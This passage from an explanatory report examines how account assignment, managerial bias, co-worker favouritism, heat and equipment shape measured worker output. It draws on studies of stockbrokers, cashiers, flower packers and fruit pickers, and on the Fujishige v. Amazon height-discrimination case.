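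Women's disadvantage was larger when Madden compared brokers of similar experience. Junior brokers tended to receive more valuable transfers, and women were more likely to be junior, so the raw comparison understated it.

### Selling from equal accounts

Women could have sold less because they had inferior accounts or because they made fewer sales from equally good ones. The departures created a natural experiment, in which events the researcher doesn't control produce conditions close to those of an experiment. For accounts that changed hands in 1995, Madden compared the new broker's 1996 commissions with the old broker's 1994 commissions, which indicated how much each account tended to trade. If women were weaker at selling, their 1996 commissions should have been a smaller share of the 1994 commissions than men's were.

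Many clients followed their old broker to a new firm, so Madden made each comparison twice, once for all transferred accounts and once for only those that stayed.

| | Melburn women | Melburn men | Jones women | Jones men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 commissions as a share of 1994's, all accounts | 57.6% | 25.8% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| The same, accounts that stayed | 129% | 65% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Accounts earning at least as much as in 1994, all accounts | 66.0% | 63.2% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
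| The same, accounts that stayed | 73.2% | 71.1% | 50.7% | 47.7% |

Only the bottom two comparisons at Melburn were statistically significant, and both favoured women. At Jones none of the differences was significant.

The absence of a significant difference is weaker evidence of equal performance than it may sound, because the data may also be compatible with a moderate difference. At Melburn, women's average ratio was 57.6% and men's was 25.8%, but the ratios varied so much between accounts that even this difference wasn't significant. A test that can't detect a difference this large could easily miss a shortfall large enough to explain part of an 11.8% pay gap. The share of accounts that did at least as well is a steadier measure, but dormant accounts may have affected it a good deal, since an account that earned nothing in either year counts as a success.

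The firms also did not assign the accounts at random. Women at Melburn were less likely than men to receive any, so those who did may have been unusually good. Madden considers this a likely reason for their strong results. It is less of a problem at Jones, where women and men were about equally likely to receive accounts.

Madden checked whether the brokers who received accounts at Jones might have been a select group among whom the usual sales gap had disappeared. The check looked at top earners, assuming they were more likely to receive accounts. Among roughly the top 40% of each sex, women's average pay was 27.3% below men's, compared with 23.3% among all brokers. These are rough estimates from banded pay data, but they don't suggest that the pay gap shrinks among top earners.

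Customers' prejudice is harder to rule out. If managers gave women only the clients who were willing to deal with a woman, the natural experiment would miss the effect of clients who were not. Madden answers that neither firm blamed its customers, and that women held almost half of large American fortunes but only 11% to 14% of the broking jobs, so there should have been plenty of willing clients. She concedes that those clients might still have traded less than the others.

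The test could also err in the opposite direction. If women also had worse offices and fewer assistants, the ratios understate the skill they needed to match men's sales.

Madden concludes that performance-support bias caused the pay gap. The evidence that women received accounts with lower past commissions is strong. The rest of the argument is by elimination, so it depends on how convincingly the natural experiment rules out a difference in how well women and men sell.

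### The defence that accounts followed results

Both firms said that past commissions determined who got new accounts, and that women received worse ones because they had produced less commission the year before. The records fit this explanation, because the difference between men's and women's transfers was no longer significant at either firm when Madden added each broker's commissions from the previous year to the analysis.

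She replied that the previous year's commissions partly reflected earlier assignments. Suppose two equally able brokers start with accounts that yield $100,000 and $80,000 a year in commissions (invented figures). The firm then gives each broker new accounts worth 10% of last year's commissions, or $10,000 and $8,000. An analysis that controls for last year's commissions will find no bias, because both brokers got what the rule prescribes. But the firm created the original difference when it handed out the first accounts. An analysis can therefore miss bias if it controls for something the bias may already have shaped.

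The reply depends on evidence that assignments were unequal early on, and Madden reports that the differences went back to the beginning of commission-based pay. It also depends on women having been as good at selling as men. If they weren't, their lower commissions would have been at least partly a fair reason to assign them less, so the dispute still depends on the natural experiment.

If the firms described their rule accurately, the gap could have persisted without any manager preferring men that year. The rule would then be a better example of disparate impact than of disparate treatment, though the earliest assignments could have involved either.

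The firms also cited research showing that women trade less than men with their own money. Madden considered this irrelevant because stockbrokers are an unusual group, and male and female brokers have the same incentive to encourage clients to trade. When the firms objected that most transfers took place within a single office, she repeated the analysis with controls for office and got very similar results.

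The plaintiffs in sex-discrimination class actions against the two firms had retained Madden as an expert witness, so she was not a disinterested researcher. She got the records through that work, but confidentiality agreements allowed her to publish only analyses that had already become public in court hearings. She therefore couldn't always use the same statistical model for both firms or run new tests, and other researchers can't check the data.

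The firms, however, had a strong incentive to find mistakes in Madden's work. According to Madden, they disputed her analysis of the total value that each broker received, but never challenged the natural experiment or the comparison of individual accounts. She told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that the women's results had surprised her because she "had sort of thought that the brokerages were right". Both cases settled before trial, and the firms agreed to more standardised rules for distributing accounts.

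### Race and access to clients

*Output-Based Performance Pay, Performance-Support Bias, and the Racial Pay Gap* (Madden and Vekker, 2017) takes a similar approach to the pay of African American brokers at one large brokerage. Account distribution was also at issue when Black brokers sued Merrill Lynch.

When sales differ by race, it is more plausible that some brokers sell less because they know fewer wealthy people. Brokers find some clients themselves, so this could happen even if the firm supports everyone equally. Madden and Vekker measured access to wealthy clients using the accounts that brokers had brought in themselves. They used sales from accounts with known histories to look for differences caused by customers' prejudice or by who becomes a broker. These measures separate outside influences from the support that the firm controls, which a simple comparison of commissions can't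 do.

They also say that a manager's bias is unlikely to affect an output count if managers don't adjust the count for their own view of quality and don't decide who gets which sales area, machine or tools. Packages per hour meets the first condition because software does the counting, but it fails the second wherever a manager decides who works in the far zone.

### When workers believe an algorithm chose

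One possible remedy is to take assignments away from managers. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested how workers respond to this at a warehouse of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For 15 days, half the pickers received their lists of items from a human distributor, while the other half scanned a barcode and received theirs from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm.

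An algorithm chose the lists for both groups, and the researchers kept them equally difficult, so only the apparent source differed, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. The pickers were paid by the hour, not per item. Those who believed an algorithm had assigned their work rated the process fairer by about one standard deviation and were 15.6% to 17.9% more productive.

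The sample was only 50 workers, but the effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers produced similar results. The difference was largest among people who cared most about fairness. Before the experiment, pickers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table, so both procedures were new to them. The comparison doesn't show whether the machine sped people up or the human distributor slowed them down.

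The result suggests that a belief about fairness can change a worker's rate. A picker who handles 300 units an hour when they trust the process might handle only 255 to 260 when they suspect favouritism. If women in a warehouse had reason to think their manager gave men the easier lists, the suspicion might lower their rates further, and in the log this would look like a lack of effort.

The researchers had made the lists equally difficult, so the algorithm had no inequality to remove, and the study does not show that algorithms assign work without bias. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an account from McGill University, likewise attributes the gain to workers' belief that the algorithm was fair, whether or not its assignments were fairer. Workers might trust software just as much if it kept sending women to the far zone, as long as nobody compared the lists.

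*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes findings on how workers respond to AI management as mixed, with better results when workers value the AI's impartiality, particularly if they expect human managers to be biased.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that followed 1,405 cases handled by 95 analysts. The analysts were randomly selected to receive their cases from either managers or an algorithm. Analysts with managers finished about 40% of their cases on time, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower for those with the algorithm. The algorithm spread the workload more evenly, but managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not. Fines and appeals did not differ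 between the two groups, so the slower analysts weren't doing more careful work.

Managers' discretion in assigning cases was useful here, but it would make a count of finished cases a misleading measure of productivity. If a complex case takes twice as long as a simple one, an experienced analyst who completes 10 complex cases looks half as productive as a novice who completes 20 simple ones. The agency could still match hard cases to experienced people and judge them fairly if it adjusted the count for difficulty.

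## Help from supervisors and co-workers

Two pickers can have the same list of items and still get different amounts of help. If a jam stops both their stations and the supervisor goes to one of them first, the other loses more scans. Employers, including the brokerages that gave women worse accounts, seldom record these differences in help.

Economists have worked around the missing records by comparing a worker's output alongside different co-workers. If the pairings are close to random, the worker's own skill can't explain why they are slower alongside one colleague than another. Three studies have done this in workplaces that counted each worker's output, so the measure didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the worker.

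### Cashiers and their managers

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers at 34 shops of a French supermarket chain. The chain measures how many items each cashier scans per minute and posts the weekly averages in the break room. It counts only the time from a customer's first item to their last, so gaps between customers don't lower the figure. The cashiers had six-month contracts, and the chain offers 30% to 40% of such workers a longer one, based partly on its performance figures.

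A computer program drew up the shifts to match expected demand. Senior cashiers could state their preferred hours but new ones couldn't, so the new cashiers worked with different managers on different days without choosing them. French law forbids asking workers their ethnicity, so specialists classified the cashiers by name. The 28% with North African or sub-Saharan African names worked similar hours to the rest, and their managers were on average as biased as those of the other cashiers.

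To measure bias, the researchers gave managers an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words. Managers sorted French and North African names along with adjectives for good and bad employees, such as "reliable" and "incompetent". If a manager sorts faster when North African names and negative adjectives belong on the same side of the screen, the score indicates a bias against North African workers. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against minorities, 20% had a slight one, 9% had little or none, and about 4% favoured minorities.

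The analysis treats a cashier's scanning speed on a given day as a sum:

speed = cashier's usual speed + b × manager's score + c × manager's score (minority cashiers only) + chance

b covers anything that makes high-scoring managers better or worse for everyone, such as a lack of skill. The estimate of interest is c, the extra change for minority cashiers. The table gives c for a manager whose score is one standard deviation higher, and the same calculation for three other outcomes.

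| Outcome | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | About 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Minority cashiers lost the minutes mainly because they were less likely to stay on after their shifts, which managers can ask people to do. The absences and lost minutes together cost them about 2.5% of their pay.

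A drop of 0.28 items a minute is 1.5%, or 4 or 5 units off a rate of 300 an hour. Some of the difference may reflect other cashiers speeding up under biased managers, though the evidence for that is weak. A minority cashier would rank the same whether the difference came from their slowing down or from others speeding up. Under a stricter calculation suited to a sample of only 34 shops, the scanning result is just within the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the result for time between customers is outside it. The results for absence and minutes worked are firmer.

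### Equal averages that hide a difference

Across all days, majority cashiers served an estimated 162 customers a day and minority cashiers served 2.8 more, which put the average minority cashier at the 53rd percentile. Comparing the two groups' averages would therefore have revealed no bias. But on days when cashiers spent at least half their time with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 14 (9%) more customers than majority cashiers, which put the average minority cashier at the 79th percentile. Cashiers' results are so close together that widening the gap by 11 customers a day raised the average minority cashier's rank by 26 percentile points.

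The minority cashiers seem to have been better at the job, but they lost that advantage because of their managers. Their case resembles the invented warehouse, where women were better pickers but both groups averaged 308.

Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain hired better minority cashiers because of statistical discrimination, or judging applicants partly by the average performance of their group. If minority cashiers do worse under biased managers, the chain will expect less of minority applicants and hire only those with stronger qualifications. Sixteen percent of the minority cashiers had more than a secondary education, compared with 5% of the others. This fits the explanation, but the researchers infer the hiring standard from the people the chain hired, not from those it turned down.

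The 79th percentile is less reliable than the estimates in the table. It is based on only 301 working days, about a tenth of those with complete data, and it compares different people, whereas they compare each cashier with herself.

The chain had little reason to notice any of this. Most cashiers were not from a minority, so cashiers as a whole did no worse under biased managers.

### Less contact with the manager

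A telephone survey of former cashiers, which about half answered, found little evidence for the obvious explanation that biased managers treated minority cashiers badly. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills or break times. These managers were less likely to send them to clean, the least popular task.

Biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's bias, minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember the manager. Cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that minority cashiers put in less effort because biased managers interacted less with them.

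Memory is a rough measure of contact, though, and the 1.5-point difference is only marginally significant. When the analysis covered only days with managers the cashier remembered, the effect of bias on scanning speed fell by just a quarter. Some of the remaining effect could come from anxiety about stereotypes that affected the interaction without the cashier or the manager being aware of it, which the survey couldn't detect.

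If the explanation is right, a cashier on a slow day was making less effort. A manager could correctly infer that from the low number, but would be wrong to conclude that the cashier usually makes little effort, because the same cashier worked faster for a different manager. In the sum for a worker's rate, this loss belongs to help (H) and not to the worker's own contribution (W), which assumes typical circumstances.

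### What the association test can support

People who take an implicit association test twice get noticeably different scores. In studies of repeat testing, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position. If the errors are random, they make the effect of bias look smaller than it is, by a factor of about 1.8 on the researchers' calculation, so they can't explain why minority cashiers did worse under high-scoring managers.

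A more serious problem is that managers took the test, on average, 17 months after the shifts in the data. If minority cashiers had, for some other reason, worked badly under certain managers, those managers might have come to associate North African names with bad work. Glover and colleagues think this unlikely because most of the managers had been at their shop for over ten years and had supervised far more people than the few new cashiers in the study. But the researchers concede that they can't rule it out.

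The bias test matters more for judging the managers than for judging the metric. If minority cashiers' scanning speed depended on which manager was on duty, the count partly measured the manager, regardless of what the test measured. The 79th-percentile figure depends more on the test, because someone has to decide which scores count as unbiased.

### Roses passed along a table

*Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms* (Hjort, 2014) analysed two years of daily output for 924 workers at a flower-packing plant in Kenya, where a co-worker controlled each packer's supply of flowers.

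The plant's workers were in teams of three, with one supplier and two processors. The supplier sorted roses from the greenhouses and laid them on the processors' tables, and the processors trimmed and bunched them. Each processor labelled her bunches with her ID number so that the plant could count her output and pay her for it. The supplier earned half as much per rose, but was paid for every rose that either processor finished. A supplier who withheld roses from one processor therefore lost money too.

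About 46% of the workers belonged to the Kikuyu or allied tribes and 54% to the Luo or allied tribes, two rival political blocs. People typically worked for about 18 days and then took two days off. When they returned, they filled the empty places in the order they arrived that morning. If ethnicity played no part in this, 25.5% of teams would be expected to come from a single bloc, and in 2007 the figure was 25.6%. Tests that also accounted for sex and past productivity found no pattern either.

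The table compares processors in mixed teams with those in single-bloc teams. It gives the differences in log points, which are close to percentages for small gaps, but a shortfall of 32 log points is about 27%.

| Processor's position | 2007 | Conflict, early 2008 | After team pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier from own bloc, other processor from the rival bloc | +7 | +9 | −4 |
| Supplier and other processor both from the rival bloc | −18 | −32 | −6 |
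| Supplier from the rival bloc, other processor from own bloc | −8 | −16 | −17 |

A hypothetical processor who finishes 300 roses an hour in a single-bloc team would, by the 2007 figures, finish about 276 if her supplier came from a rival bloc and the other processor came from her own. If the other processor belonged to the supplier's bloc instead, she would finish only 250 and the other processor about 322. Suppliers were passing on too few roses and sending more of them to processors from their own bloc.

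Differences in skill don't explain this. All-Kikuyu and all-Luo teams had almost the same output. When a single-bloc team became mixed because a similarly productive worker from the other bloc replaced one of its members, output fell by 5% to 8%, and nearly all of the drop came on the first day. Replacements from the same bloc made no significant difference.

Language differences are also an unlikely cause, because teams that mixed Luo and Luhya workers did as well as unmixed teams. The Luhya speak a Bantu language, as the Kikuyu do, and the Luo do not, but the Luhya and Luo were political allies.

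### Conflict and team pay at the plant

The rival blocs backed different candidates in Kenya's presidential election of December 2007, and the violence after the disputed result killed more than 1,200 people. The flower workers lived on the farm, and production continued with little extra absence. Output in single-bloc teams hardly changed, but the shortfall nearly doubled where a supplier served two processors from the rival bloc. Hjort found no sign that suppliers' behaviour returned to normal in the nine months after the conflict ended.

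Six weeks into the conflict, the plant started paying the two processors for their combined output. A supplier could no longer raise one processor's pay above the other's by sending that processor more roses, and the large gap in their output disappeared. Total output in those teams rose by 4%. Team pay made no difference when both processors came from the rival bloc, because a supplier could still lower their pay by passing on fewer roses. An employer that measured teams instead of individuals would therefore remove the distortion caused by favoring one teammate over the other, but not the one caused by undersupplying a whole team.

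Managers seem not to have known about any of this in 2007, although they had a daily record of every processor's output. Both blocs included suppliers and processors, so the losses lowered the two blocs' average output by similar amounts. The averages would differ if one bloc held most of the supplying jobs. For example, if bloc A provided 90% of suppliers and half the processors, and everyone behaved as in 2007, processors from bloc A would average about 306 an hour on the 300-rose scale and those from bloc B about 268, with no difference in skill. If each bloc provided half the suppliers, both would average 287.

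### Friends on a fruit farm

Workers can receive unequal help even when no one is hostile to them. In *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) studied managers on a British soft-fruit farm who favoured their friends.

Each manager supervised about 20 pickers, whom the farm paid by the kilogram. The manager gave each picker a row, moved them to a new one when they finished, and replaced their full crates with empty ones. Some rows have more fruit or are easier to pick. A picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses about 8% of their output.

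Pickers and managers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived in caravans on the farm. The researchers counted a picker and a manager as connected if they had the same nationality, lived within five caravans of each other or arrived at about the same time. A senior employee sent people to different fields each day according to the fruit, so most pickers worked under connected managers on some days and not on others.

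Managers earned a fixed wage until 27 June 2003, halfway through the season. The researchers then added a bonus that grew with the average productivity of the pickers in the field. They didn't change the pickers' pay.

Under fixed wages, pickers were 9.5% more productive when connected to their manager, according to Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul's 2006 working paper. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the published results gives 9%. The farm's records showed which managers were in the field but not which of them supervised each picker, so the 9.5% estimate compares days when a picker was connected to all the managers present with days when the picker was connected to none.

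Once managers could earn the bonus, being connected to them no longer helped workers, which suggests favouritism. If managers had understood or motivated their friends better, a bonus for output should have led them to use that advantage more. The benefit of being connected was also larger when fewer co-workers shared it, as one would expect if a manager can only bring one crate at a time.

Ukrainians made up 29% of the pickers, but all the managers were Polish, Bulgarian or Lithuanian. Ukrainians could therefore be connected to a manager only through where they lived or when they arrived. The study compares each picker with themselves, so it doesn't estimate a gap between nationalities. But managers who favoured their compatriots would have put Ukrainians at a disadvantage, even without a rule that mentioned nationality.

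Bandiera and colleagues found that under the bonus, managers redirected their effort to the most able pickers, whether or not those pickers were their friends, so help was still unequal. In a companion study of the same bonus, summarised by Innovation Growth Lab, average productivity rose by 21% and the productivity gap between workers widened. The least able pickers got less work, and the farm was more likely to dismiss them.

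Helping the best workers most is good for output, but it distorts comparisons between individuals. Suppose two pickers' own contributions are 300 and 270 units an hour, and the manager's help raises the faster one's rate by 10 but lowers the slower one's by 10. Their logged rates are then 310 and 260, so the measured gap is 50 when the real one is 30. If one group includes more beginners, its measured shortfall will be larger than its real one, even if the manager favours neither group.

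### Where software sets the pace

All three studies compare the same worker, or equally able workers, with different supervisors or co-workers, so they are good evidence that other people caused part of the count. The effect sizes are harder to apply to workplaces where software decides what each worker handles next, because none of these workplaces used software this way. The supermarkets come closest, since a program drew up the schedule and the employer recorded every cashier's scanning speed, but even there the manager made a difference.

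The Kenyan losses depended on a person who could see who was next in line and choose what to pass on. Nobody can do this if a machine brings the items. Warehouse workers who stock the shelves affect the pickers who come later, but they may not know who those pickers will be, which makes it hard to favour anyone. An effect as large as 18% would be surprising in that setting.

Attention from managers could matter more or less in a warehouse than it did in the supermarkets. A picker who takes instructions from a screen may depend less on a supervisor's encouragement. Some contact with managers may also be disciplinary, as with Amazon's audits of its slowest workers, and the French results don't show whether such contact makes anyone faster.

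When conveyors jam, scanners fail or stations run out of boxes, a supervisor with several calls has to choose whom to help first, which is a closer equivalent to the crates at the fruit farm. Employers that rotate staff at random could look for such effects in their own records, as Hjort did at the flower plant.

Software can also add to a manager's influence. It counts the minutes a picker waits for help as time off task, and the manager who decides whether to excuse them may be the one who was slow to help. If the system also recorded when the picker asked for help and when help arrived, the employer could subtract the wait and check whether some groups regularly waited longer.

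## Heat, equipment and body size

Two pickers with equally easy lists and equally quick supervisors can still work in different conditions. One may be on an upper floor under a hot roof, or have a scanner that keeps losing its connection. Even at identical stations, only one of them may be able to reach the top shelf.

A group's output can fall because its members work more often in a hot or badly equipped area (unequal exposure), or because the same conditions slow them more than other workers (unequal effect). Suppose a hot floor slows every picker by 30 units an hour, and women spend 40% of their hours there while men spend 20%. Women lose 12 units an hour on average and men lose 6, so unequal exposure alone creates a gap of 6. If the heat slows women by 40 units an hour and men still by 30, women lose 16 on average and the gap grows to 10.

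With s for the share of hours spent on the hot floor and e for the loss per hour there:

gap = (s women − s men) × e men + s women × (e women − e men)

gap = 0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 + 4 = 10

If the employer rotates staff so that everyone spends 30% of their hours on the hot floor, the part of the gap caused by unequal exposure disappears, but a gap of 3 remains because the heat still slows women more. Rotation doesn't help when the shelf is too high at every station.

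### Heat, light and air

Chang, Graff Zivin and colleagues, in *Particulate Pollution and the Productivity of Pear Packers* (2016), compared payroll records from a packing plant with outdoor readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to drift indoors and get deep into the lungs. Packers earned more when they packed more, so the researchers used hourly earnings to measure output. They had mistaken the PM2.5 readings for six-day averages, but each covered only one day in six. In their *Corrigendum* (2019), they repeated the analysis using only the days with a reading, which left 33 days across three packing seasons.

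With the original statistical controls, an extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air was associated with a loss of $0.86 an hour, about 12% of average earnings. With simpler controls, which the researchers thought better suited to so few days, the loss was $0.59, or about 8%. Proportional losses would reduce a normal rate of 300 items an hour to 263 and 275, respectively.

Chang and colleagues conclude that pollution lowers indoor workers' output, but their data don't reliably show by how much. Chance alone would produce an effect as large as the $0.59 about 9% of the time, and the estimate shrinks to $0.10 when the analysis controls more flexibly for temperature. Only one of the 33 days had more than 25 micrograms, and that was during a large wildfire.

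In *The Light and the Heat*, Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2020) combined weather records with the daily output of production lines in garment factories around Bangalore, India. Output fell as the temperature rose. The factories were also installing LED lights to save energy. Because LEDs give off less heat than conventional bulbs, the factory floors became cooler and output rose, particularly on hot days. When the researchers counted the extra output as well as the energy savings, the lights paid for themselves in about a sixth of the time.

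The 2014 draft by Adhvaryu and colleagues estimated that LEDs removed 75% of the loss that came with higher temperatures. It found no effect of temperature on same-day attendance, which suggests that heat slowed people at work and didn't just keep them at home. If a manager had compared the output of a line under LEDs with that of a line under old bulbs, part of the difference would have come from the lighting.

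*The impact of workplace heat and cold on work time loss* analysed video of 603 full shifts second by second, filmed in several countries between 2016 and 2024. Workers lost the least time at 18 °C, and lost more with every degree above or below that.

Hot weather can also raise a worker's output count. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a work on how to evaluate scientific analysis, includes a reanalysis of published estimates for food couriers. Each courier completed 7.3% more lunchtime orders on days of 35 to 36 °C than on days of 20 °C, and 18% more on days above 40 °C, presumably because more customers wanted to avoid going out in the heat. A courier who worked only on mild days would look less productive than one who worked through a heatwave.

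These findings show that working conditions change output, so unequal exposure to them can create a gap between groups. They don't estimate a gap between men and women or between older and younger workers, and an employer would still have to check who works where.

Some evidence suggests that heat affects men's and women's working time differently. *Extreme Temperatures and Non-Work at Work* (Belloc, Gimenez-Nadal and Molina, 2025) used American time-use data from 2003 to 2019. It found that women in non-supervised occupations spent 6.79 more minutes at work not working on days of at least 100 °F (38 °C) than on comfortable days, while men showed no such increase. If a picker who handles 300 items an hour lost those minutes from an eight-hour shift, her average would fall to about 296. But people in non-supervised jobs can probably pause more freely than a picker whose scanner times every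 gap. *Gender, Weather Shocks, and Labor Supply Decisions* (Labrador-Bernate, 2025) found that one extra day above 33 °C cut the weekly hours of women in Colombian cities by about 20 minutes, which would not by itself lower an hourly rate.

Amazon workers interviewed for the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) said the company didn't lower its expectations in extreme heat, and one in Florida said it still expected 300 packages an hour. Amazon replied that nearly all employees in its North American fulfilment centres work in climate-controlled buildings, and that it encourages everyone to take a cool-down break whenever they need one. It didn't say whether those breaks count as time off task.

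### A five-foot picker and an eight-foot shelf

*Fujishige v. Amazon*, the lawsuit that alleged a combined "Productivity Score", was about unequal effect. Amy Fujishige, who is five feet (152 cm) tall, worked as a picker and counter at Amazon's warehouse in Sacramento, California, for about ten months from September 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised her allegations, which have not gone to trial.

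She took items from "pods", movable shelving units eight feet tall, and scanned them. Amazon's safety rules didn't allow workers to raise their arms above their heads to reach an item, so they had to use the stepladder at their station. They then had to push it back, because a ladder left out is a hazard and may block the next bin. Anyone who still couldn't reach had to call a process assistant, an employee who helps with such problems. Fujishige said each floor had only one assistant, who was hard to find.

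She could not reach the top of a pod without calling the assistant or breaking the rule against overreaching. Amazon reprimanded her for not using the stepladder. She said she had skipped it to stay out of the bottom 5% of scores, and that following the rules made her slower than taller colleagues at the same tasks, which lowered her units per hour and raised her time off task. Amazon dismissed her on 8 July 2021 after six written warnings under the productivity policy.

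Other workers gave the Senate staff similar accounts about stepladders. "People are scared to take time to grab step stools", one said, because they want to keep up their rate. Another said that fetching a stool every time would lead to time off task. These accounts support Fujishige's claim that using the ladder takes time, but not her claim that women lose more time to it.

### How much a stepladder could cost

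Suppose a picker normally takes 12 seconds per item, or 300 an hour, but needs the ladder for 10% of items, and each use adds 15 seconds. Her average time is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 27, or 13.5 seconds, so her rate falls to 267. More generally, if she needs the ladder for a share p of items and it adds t seconds each time:

rate = 3,600 ÷ (12 + p × t)

| Share of items that need the ladder | 5 extra seconds | 15 extra seconds | 30 extra seconds |
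|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 294 | 282 | 267 |
| 10% | 288 | 267 | 240 |
| 20% | 277 | 240 | 200 |

These figures are illustrative, since neither the share of items delayed nor the length of the delay is known for Sacramento. To reach 300 items an hour with a 15-second delay on 10% of them, the shorter picker would have to handle each item in 10.5 seconds, not counting the ladder. A taller colleague working at that pace would score 343. If the shorter picker kept her original pace and spent five minutes of the hour waiting for a process assistant, her rate would drop from 267 to 244, and the wait might count as time off task.

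Suppose 40% of women and 5% of men need the ladder for 10% of items, and everyone would otherwise pick 300 items an hour. The women average 287 and the men 298, although the formula includes neither sex nor height. This gap is part of conditions (C) in the sum for a worker's rate, even though everyone uses the same equipment.

Equipment can also fit tall people badly. The Senate staff saw stations where workers had to take packages from below knee height. In 2020 an Amazon project called Blue Sky studied how to reduce the risk of injury to taller packers, but Amazon never carried out the project's recommendations. According to a later internal document, the project had offered no solution for anyone else. Whether a station slows short or tall workers more depends on where most of the items are.

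Amazon says its software now directs workers to pick and stow in their "power zone", between mid-thigh and shoulder, and that some sites have adjustable workstations. Both should help, but the height of the zone depends on the height of the worker. If shoulders are at about four-fifths of a person's height, the zone ends at 48 inches for someone five feet tall and at 60 inches for someone six feet three. A bin at 54 inches would be in the taller worker's zone but above the shorter worker's.

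### Why the court dismissed the case

Fujishige sued in August 2022 and sought to represent other women who worked with pods. She argued that the policy had a disparate impact on women, mainly because they are shorter on average. Judge Edward Davila granted Amazon's motion to dismiss on 30 January 2024.

The judge found that she had not isolated a specific practice. She said she was challenging the weekly ranking and the warnings for the bottom 5%. But by her own account, the score behind the ranking combined units per hour, time off task and unknown factors, and the policy covered an open-ended range of jobs. Any of those factors could put a worker in the bottom 5%, and she didn't appear to challenge them individually. He compared her complaint to the one in *Obrien v. Amazon*, an age-discrimination case that had failed for a similar reason.

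Fujishige argued that her case was different because height is measurable, fixed in adulthood and different on average between the sexes. The judge answered that a person's height "may or may not be correlated with their gender". That is a strange reply to a claim about groups. Men are taller than women on average, and Amazon's objection was to the conclusions she drew from this difference.

The judge in Davila also found that the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged causation. She didn't need statistics at this stage, but she offered only what she had seen in ten months at one warehouse. She said that women of similar height kept getting warnings, and that the vast majority of the people she knew to have received them were women. The judge thought those women could have received warnings for many reasons unrelated to height or sex, including more time off task.

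Time off task is a weak example, because Fujishige had alleged that the ladder and the waits increased it. But the judge was right that her observations couldn't establish a disparity. If 80% of the pickers in a building are women, about 80% of the warnings will go to women even when both sexes are equally likely to get one.

The judge ruled on the adequacy of the complaint and didn't settle whether the pods put women at a disadvantage. Fujishige had until 29 February 2024 to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Gets Respite in Warehouse Worker Sex Discrimination Suit* (2024) described the company as "tentatively free" of the case. It is unclear what happened after the deadline.

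### Data that could have tested the claim

Amazon's scan log records who scanned each item, where and when. To test Fujishige's claim, an analyst would also need the height of each bin, the height and sex of each worker, and records of warnings and calls to process assistants.

The analyst could start by comparing each picker's times for high and low bins. Suppose short pickers average 12 seconds for low bins and 27 for high ones, while tall pickers average 12 and 14. High bins take short pickers 15 seconds longer and tall pickers 2 seconds longer, so being short adds 13 seconds per high item. This calculation compares pickers with themselves, so it isn't affected if one group is faster in general. Comparing people only within the same site, role and week would address much of the judge's concern about different conditions.

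Comparing short men and tall women would also help test whether reach is the problem. If it is, short men should lose about as much time on high bins as short women, and tall women should lose little. If women of every height were slower on high bins, something other than reach would be involved.

Next, the analyst could subtract the extra seconds from each worker's time, rank everyone again and identify the new bottom 5%. Suppose two-thirds of the pickers are women, and 6% of women and 3% of men originally received a warning. If 5.1% of women and 4.8% of men would receive one under the new ranking, the gap would have shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.3, so reach would explain most of the original gap. If the gap barely changed, Fujishige's explanation would be wrong or would account for only a small part of it.

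A short picker who works without the ladder could spoil this test, because her times would look like a tall picker's. The analyst would need to know who got hurt and who used the ladder, perhaps from observing a sample of shifts.

### When the unsafe method is faster

In the example, a five-foot picker who uses the ladder scores 267 and one who overreaches scores 300. The count rewards breaking the safety rule unless a manager sees it. This is another case of deficiency, because the count leaves out safe technique.

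Amazon's policy requires at least two people to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds, but workers told Senate staff that waiting for a colleague would make them fall behind. A colleague who helps also scans fewer items and may be recorded as idle.

Amazon's Project Soteria studied whether speed leads to injuries. It began in 2020, after total injury rates in the company's warehouses fell 40% from their 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and considered 42 possible factors. Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight they lifted. At some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed.

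Amazon had paused those warnings in March 2020, and the Soteria team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. According to the Senate report, Amazon's leaders refused a request to extend the pause and asked for recommendations that wouldn't reduce productivity or delay deliveries. When warnings resumed that October, Amazon limited them to the slowest 3% of workers, but later returned to 5%.

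The correlation doesn't prove that warnings cause injuries. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury. The pause coincided with other changes, including unlimited unpaid time off, which Soteria also linked to fewer injuries.

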